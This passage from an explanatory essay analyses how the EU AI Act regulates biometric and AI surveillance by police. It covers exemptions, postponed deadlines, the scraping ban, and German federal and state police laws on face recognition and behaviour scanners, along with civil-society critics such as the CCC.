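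The EU's own databases get the longest delay. Annex X lists seven sets of laws on these databases, which include Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' biometric data, and the Entry/Exit System, which records travellers from outside the EU at the external border. AI components in service there before August 2027 do not have to comply with the Act until the end of 2030. *Cop out security exemptions in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Statewatch, a group that monitors European policing, reports that eu-LISA, which runs the databases, is building tools to profile and assess travellers algorithmically. If an agency installed such a tool before the deadline, it would have more than three extra years to comply. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply regardless, and anyone evaluating one of the databases before then has to take the Act's requirements into account.

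### National security and the EU's powers

None of these rules apply to a system used exclusively for national security. Article 2(3) exempts such use by any kind of body, including an intelligence service, a police unit or a private contractor. The Act does not define national security, so a government could be tempted to stretch the term to cover a large demonstration or a summit.

The exemption for national security has two limits. The Act counts preventing threats to public security as law enforcement, so it covers ordinary crowd policing. It also covers a system first used by an intelligence service as soon as someone uses it for police work. The legislators had little choice about the exemption, since the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states alone. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply.

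Peuker goes further and would deny the EU any power over purely domestic policing. The legislators relied on Article 16, the EU's power over data protection, only for the police rules. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the other prohibitions have a different legal basis. The EU had already used Article 16 for its 2016 directive on police data, which also covers domestic investigations. Peuker's reading would seem to put much of that directive in doubt too, which makes the reading less attractive. The Act also intrudes on the states in only one direction, since it prevents them from allowing more surveillance but never obliges them to allow any.

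The choice of Article 16 does, however, limit where the rules apply. Denmark does not take part in EU justice policy, so the prohibition on live identification by police and the rules on searching recordings do not bind it. Ireland is exempt to the extent that it has stayed out of the relevant police cooperation.

### Which rules apply now?

The ban on live identification and its exceptions have applied since 2 February 2025. In December 2026, police therefore cannot legally use live cameras to search for the robber in any country that is bound by the rule and has not passed a law permitting such searches.

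The safeguards for recordings do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The delay covers Article 26(10), which requires authorisation and bars untargeted use, as well as the rule on two-person checks and the high-risk classification of migration systems. The Parliament and Council explained that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were late. That is a fair reason to give manufacturers more time, but a poor one for postponing Article 26(10), because a judge does not need a technical standard to approve or refuse a search.

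If a police force installs its face search software before December 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply. The 2024 text already included the 2030 date. According to the amendment's recitals, further copies of the same model get the same grace period, even when a provider sells them after the December 2027 cutoff.

The delay also leaves one point unclear in the rules on live identification. Article 5(2) already makes a fundamental rights assessment under Article 27 a condition of every live search, but Article 27 does not apply until December 2027. The safer reading is that police must do the assessment anyway.

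Until the postponed rules take effect, the 2016 directive and national police law govern searches of recordings. The directive allows police to process biometric data only where this is strictly necessary, the law authorises it and appropriate safeguards are in place. It does not require a court to approve each search, so whether police need court approval to trace the robber through a week of recordings depends on the country where the robbery took place.

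## How did Kurz judge the 2024 text, and do later German laws support that judgement?

Kurz has published no known verdict on the finished AI Act, so Kurz's views on its merits, its worst failing and how Germany should respond are unknown. Kurz's documented statements since December 2023 are a press comment from August 2025 and the announcements of two talks in October 2026, all about German surveillance plans. The CCC and its allies predicted that the Act's exceptions would encourage more surveillance, and German events can test that prediction.

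### A letter and a hearing

Seventeen organisations made the prediction in an open letter to the Bundestag on 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament adopted the Act. The letter, also available as AlgorithmWatch's *Menschenrechte schützen* (2024), concedes that the Act in principle prohibits biometric surveillance in public. But it argues that the far-reaching exceptions for police and security authorities invite governments across Europe to expand such surveillance, and it calls for a national ban. EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) also criticises the Act, calling it "disappointingly full of holes", but describes some positive aspects, including new opportunities to oppose the technology.

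The Act left room for stricter national rules, as the European Commission told the Bundestag.

Matthias Marx of the CCC asked for such a ban in June 2024, at a Bundestag hearing on a bill to amend the Federal Data Protection Act. The bill did not contain one. Simone Ruf of Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte and the police side both supported Marx. Heise online's *Data protection amendment* called this a surprising consensus. But what an expert says at a hearing does not bind any police force, and Germany did not pass the ban.

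German police were already under criticism for secretly using a real-time system, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers call for bans on biometric surveillance*. In Saxony, a system called PerIS scanned number plates and the faces of drivers and passengers. Biometric Update's *Draft bill allowing German police to search web with facial recognition panned* reports that it could process faces "with a time delay of a few seconds". The state's data protection office complained that the police had not submitted the required impact assessment, and the Pirate Party argued that the legal basis had expired at the end of 2023.

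The Act's exceptions cannot have caused any of this, because Saxony's police were using the system before the Act existed. Here the Act limits what the state can do. A delay of a few seconds is hardly "significant", so since February 2025 a scan like this has needed both a purpose on the Act's list and a national law that permits it.

### The 2024 security package

In August 2024 a man killed three people with a knife at a festival in Solingen, and within weeks the federal government proposed a "security package". It included new powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the federal police to compare faces and voices automatically with publicly accessible personal data from the internet. In an assessment for the Bundestag, the legal scholar Stephan Schindler (2024) examined these powers against the constitution, the EU's police data directive and the AI Act, and judged them a considerable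 interference with fundamental rights. The CCC signed another open letter, published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2024), demanding a life free from mass surveillance and control.

In October the Bundestag passed the package as two laws. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, blocked the one with the police powers, partly because conservative-led states found it too weak. The other took effect and allows the asylum office to search the internet using the photograph of an applicant who has no valid passport. This sequence fits a fear that Clara Bünger, a Left Party member of the Bundestag, later expressed. According to junge Welt, she feared that the interior minister would test the most serious intrusions on people seeking protection and gradually extend them to everyone.

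The letter of March 2024 does not explain the package well. The Act's exceptions for live identification do not authorise anyone to search the internet, and German legislators could have proposed the same power without an AI Act. The knife attack better explains the timing.

### Live cameras in Frankfurt and at railway stations

The prediction fits live face recognition much better. Hesse changed its police law in December 2024, and police have used the technology around Frankfurt's main station since summer 2025. The permitted purposes closely follow the first two on the Act's list, and a judge has to approve the search. No hit rate or count of false alarms from Frankfurt is known, so the results can't be compared with the Südkreuz figures.

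The public argument for the cameras was broader than that. In *Mehr Sicherheit mit KI-Gesichtserkennung?*, Trautmann describes an underpass near Marburg station that many women avoid because of rapes and robberies there. Face recognition could do little to protect them unless the attacker was already on a watch list.

The federal police, who ran the Südkreuz trial, now have the power it was meant to prepare. taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) reports that the Bundestag voted in July to allow real-time face recognition in "special danger situations" at stations and other places the force is responsible for. That vote had to be repeated because of a mishap. The final roll-call vote took place on 25 September, according to Hausding's *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). This time the coalition had the absolute majority it needed,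 and the Bundesrat approved the law the same day, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026).

The interior ministry's plans of 2017 and 2020 show that it wanted these powers before the Act. But Horst Seehofer had shelved the later plan because of open questions, and the Act settled some of the legal ones by setting out a list of purposes and a procedure that a state could more or less copy into its own police law. This is the kind of invitation the letter described, though nobody can show that the governments would have held back without it.

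But the list rules out much of what the earlier plans would have allowed. Germany can no longer permit live searches for pickpockets or people banned from a station, which it could have done subject only to its constitution and data protection law.

### Searching the internet for a face

In May 2025, the new coalition agreed to revive the police powers that had failed in 2024. The interior ministry under Alexander Dobrindt then drafted two laws dated 26 June, which netzpolitik.org published on 23 July. The Bundestag's research service lists these dates in a paper on the drafts and EU law. Gesellschaft für Informatik (2025), the German association of computer scientists, explains the split by noting that only the second law needs the Bundesrat's consent. The first could therefore survive a veto like the one in 2024.

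On 8 August the CCC and other groups used an open letter, D64's *Alle werden überwacht* (2025), to ask the government to withdraw the drafts. The accompanying press release, Humanistische Union's *Zivilgesellschaft kritisiert Unsicherheitspaket 2.0*, contains Kurz's fullest statement on biometric searches since the Act. Speaking for the CCC, Kurz called the plans dangerous and said they should be rejected outright. Kurz warned that millions of faces in pictures and films shared every day would become "biometric raw material" for automated police searches, and that this would change the internet as a public space. Kurz also accused Dobrindt of ignoring European data protection rules.

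Kurz did not mention the AI Act, but others in the same press release did. Stefan Hügel of Humanistische Union said the databases would violate it. Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch said that Dobrindt was in effect proposing a gigantic face database of all citizens, and that EU law prohibited exactly that.

They were referring to Article 5(1)(e), which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or surveillance footage. Scraping means collecting material automatically. The prohibition applies to both companies and authorities, with no exception for the police. It covers only faces, so it would not prohibit a database of voices.

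The government's best answer is that its bills authorise a comparison, not a database. A search for one suspect is also targeted, at least in its purpose. Such a search can be useful, as in the case of Daniela Klette, a former member of the Red Army Faction who had been in hiding for decades. Journalists using a commercial face search engine found recent pictures of her online before police arrested her in February 2024.

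The trouble is that the software needs a template of every picture it compares with the suspect's. Suppose there are 10 billion pictures of faces online and the police have 1,000 processors, each of which can convert 100 pictures a second. One pass through the pictures would take about 28 hours, not counting the time to download them, and the police would have to start again for the next suspect. A search engine avoids this by collecting the pictures and storing their templates beforehand, so that each search takes seconds. These figures are invented, but the point would hold even if they were off by a factor of ten. Dirk Lewandowski, an expert on search engines, concluded in a technical report that a practicable search requires a database.

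If the police build that database themselves, they probably could not comply with Article 5(1)(e), because they cannot know in advance whose faces they will need. Fetching pictures only from a few accounts, such as those of a suspect's friends, would be targeted and probably lawful under this article, but it is a much smaller power than the one critics fear. The police could also pay for searches in a private company's database. It is debatable whether a customer then "uses" the prohibited system, but the company would be breaking the law if it had scraped the pictures indiscriminately.

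A search of 10 billion pictures would also produce about 10,000 wrong matches at the earlier example's rate of one per million comparisons. A search engine would show only the closest matches, but these might still include a stranger who looks very much like the suspect.

Critics also raise objections under the German constitution that would stand even without the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch (2026) points out that the searches would be secret and would affect everyone with a picture or recording online, including pictures from demonstrations, church services and union rallies. The Federal Constitutional Court has set strict conditions for automated scanning of number plates, which are far less sensitive than faces. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026) adds that the drafts would let the police pass data to private companies for training AI.

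The state governments had a different complaint. Biometric Update's *Germany moves to allow police facial recognition searches of online images* reports that the Bundesrat, commenting on the criminal procedure bill, warned that a related power to analyse police data would be "ineffective" in states without their own legal basis. The Bundestag first debated the new digital powers on 8 July 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026). At a committee hearing on three government bills on 21 September, opinions ranged from approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026).

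### Has the scraping ban stopped PimEyes?

PimEyes is a search engine for faces. Anyone can upload a photograph of a stranger and get links to other pictures of that person. In 2024, Biometric Update expected the scraping ban to block such companies. The ban seems clearly to cover PimEyes, because a face search engine has to collect faces before anyone knows who will be looked up.

Enforcement has been poor, however. A critical paper before the Bundestag describes enforcement as having failed, and criticises Germany's law implementing the AI Act for setting no limits on remote identification. The paper cites the €20 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on Clearview AI, an American company with a similar database, under the older data protection rules. The AI Act raises the maximum to €35 million, or 7% of worldwide turnover if that is more. But a larger fine makes little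 difference if the company has no office or assets in the EU from which to collect it.

The ban is easier to enforce against a German police force, since people can take it to court. The Act lets each member state decide whether its authorities can be fined, but a judge who found that a German law conflicted with Article 5(1)(e) would have to disregard that law. The ban may therefore be more effective against the federal bills than against the companies that EU legislators probably had in mind.

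### The states' police laws

German states are also expanding police use of AI. Jennissen (2026), in *KI für alle*, describes a wave of new police laws that would allow AI monitoring of public spaces and make the internet a police database. Glismann (2026), in *Linke und Grüne ziehen vor den Verfassungsgerichtshof*, reports that Berlin's coalition of conservatives and Social Democrats has already allowed AI video surveillance and biometric searches of the internet, and that the Left and the Greens have asked the state's constitutional court to review these powers. Any conflict between the scraping ban and the federal bills would also apply to Berlin's internet searches.

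Thuringia's bill combines face recognition, behaviour scanners and automated data analysis, according to the Chaos Computer Club's *Polizeigesetz* (2026). The state government presents it partly as protection for victims, especially women threatened with violence. Digitalcourage (2026), a digital rights group, replies that behaviour scanners and biometric internet searches are not precise tools for protecting them. The objection is reasonable, because the police usually know a violent former partner's name and address. Schwarzbeck (2026) reports in *„Verfassungsrechtlich ist das nicht tragbar“* that numerous experts considered the bill incompatible with the constitution. Several repeated their criticism to the state parliament's interior committee in late August.

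In Schleswig-Holstein, by contrast, the Greens govern with the conservatives and share responsibility for a bill, introduced on 24 March 2026, that provides for behaviour scanners and face recognition. Schwarzbeck (2026) reports in *Schwarz-Grün will dich beim Autofahren filmen* that in July the coalition added to the bill armed drones and cameras that detect drivers holding a phone. Criticism from within the Greens has been severe. Their interior spokesman, Jan Kürschner, said in an interview with Geißlinger (2026), *Grünen-Politiker über Polizeigesetzpläne*, that freedom can be fragile. The Chaos Computer Club published its objections in *CCC nimmt Stellung zu geplantem Überwachungsbündel für die Polizei Schleswig-Holsteins* (2026) on 7 December, the day the state parliament was due to debate the bill.

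The activist group freiheitsfoo (2026) says that the police already match biometric data unlawfully and that part of that bill would only legalise existing practice. A case from Ulm in Baden-Württemberg raises the same suspicion. Rochel (2026) reports in *Kritik an Gesichtserkennung bei Demo-Teilnehmenden* that an officer investigating Palestine activists allegedly used face recognition to identify uninvolved people at a demonstration. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte considers this unlawful and says that the police were investigating at random. The Act did not authorise the officer to do this, but it offered the demonstrators little protection because its rules on retrospective identification do not apply until December 2027. After that they should help, since attending a demonstration does not make someone a potential suspect.

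### Kurz on behaviour scanners

Kurz's talks of October 2026 concern this wave of state laws. According to the announcement of her 30 October keynote, the states have given their police automated data analysis, behaviour scanners, remote biometric identification and more state trojans (spyware that police secretly install on suspects' devices). Kurz treats the states as the driving force and does not mention the AI Act. Her account is broadly right, although Schleswig-Holstein's parliament was still working on its bill.

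The earlier talk, on 17 October, was for a young audience at a congress of the coding programme Jugend hackt. According to the announcement, Kurz set out in *Anonymität 404* (2026) to explain what happens when people trigger a system through "conspicuous behaviour" such as "aimless wandering" or "repeated appearance".

A typical behaviour scanner estimates where a person's joints are in each video frame and reduces the person to a moving stick figure. A second program compares the movements with learned patterns, such as a punch, a kick or a fall. If the match is close enough, an officer receives an alert and looks at the picture. Police have tested such software in Mannheim since 2018 and in Hamburg since 2023, junge Welt reports, and Bremen planned to introduce it in trams at the end of 2026.

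An officer can check whether someone threw a punch, but aimless wandering is an interpretation of someone's movements, and it fits a homeless person or somebody whose train is late just as well as a thief. Repeated appearance is even harder for the software to detect, because it must recognise that the person at the kiosk this afternoon also stood there this morning. It needs no biometric data if it does this by clothing. Using the face or gait comes close to remote biometric identification, but a system that only recognises the same unknown person again, without establishing who it is, could fall outside the prohibition.

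Parliament tried to include behavioural profiling in the Act's bans, but the attempt failed in 2023. The Act therefore hardly restrains behaviour scanners, and its exceptions did not enable them. Mannheim began testing the scanners three years before the Commission proposed the Act. Any limits on what counts as suspicious behaviour will have to come from the state parliaments and the constitutional courts.
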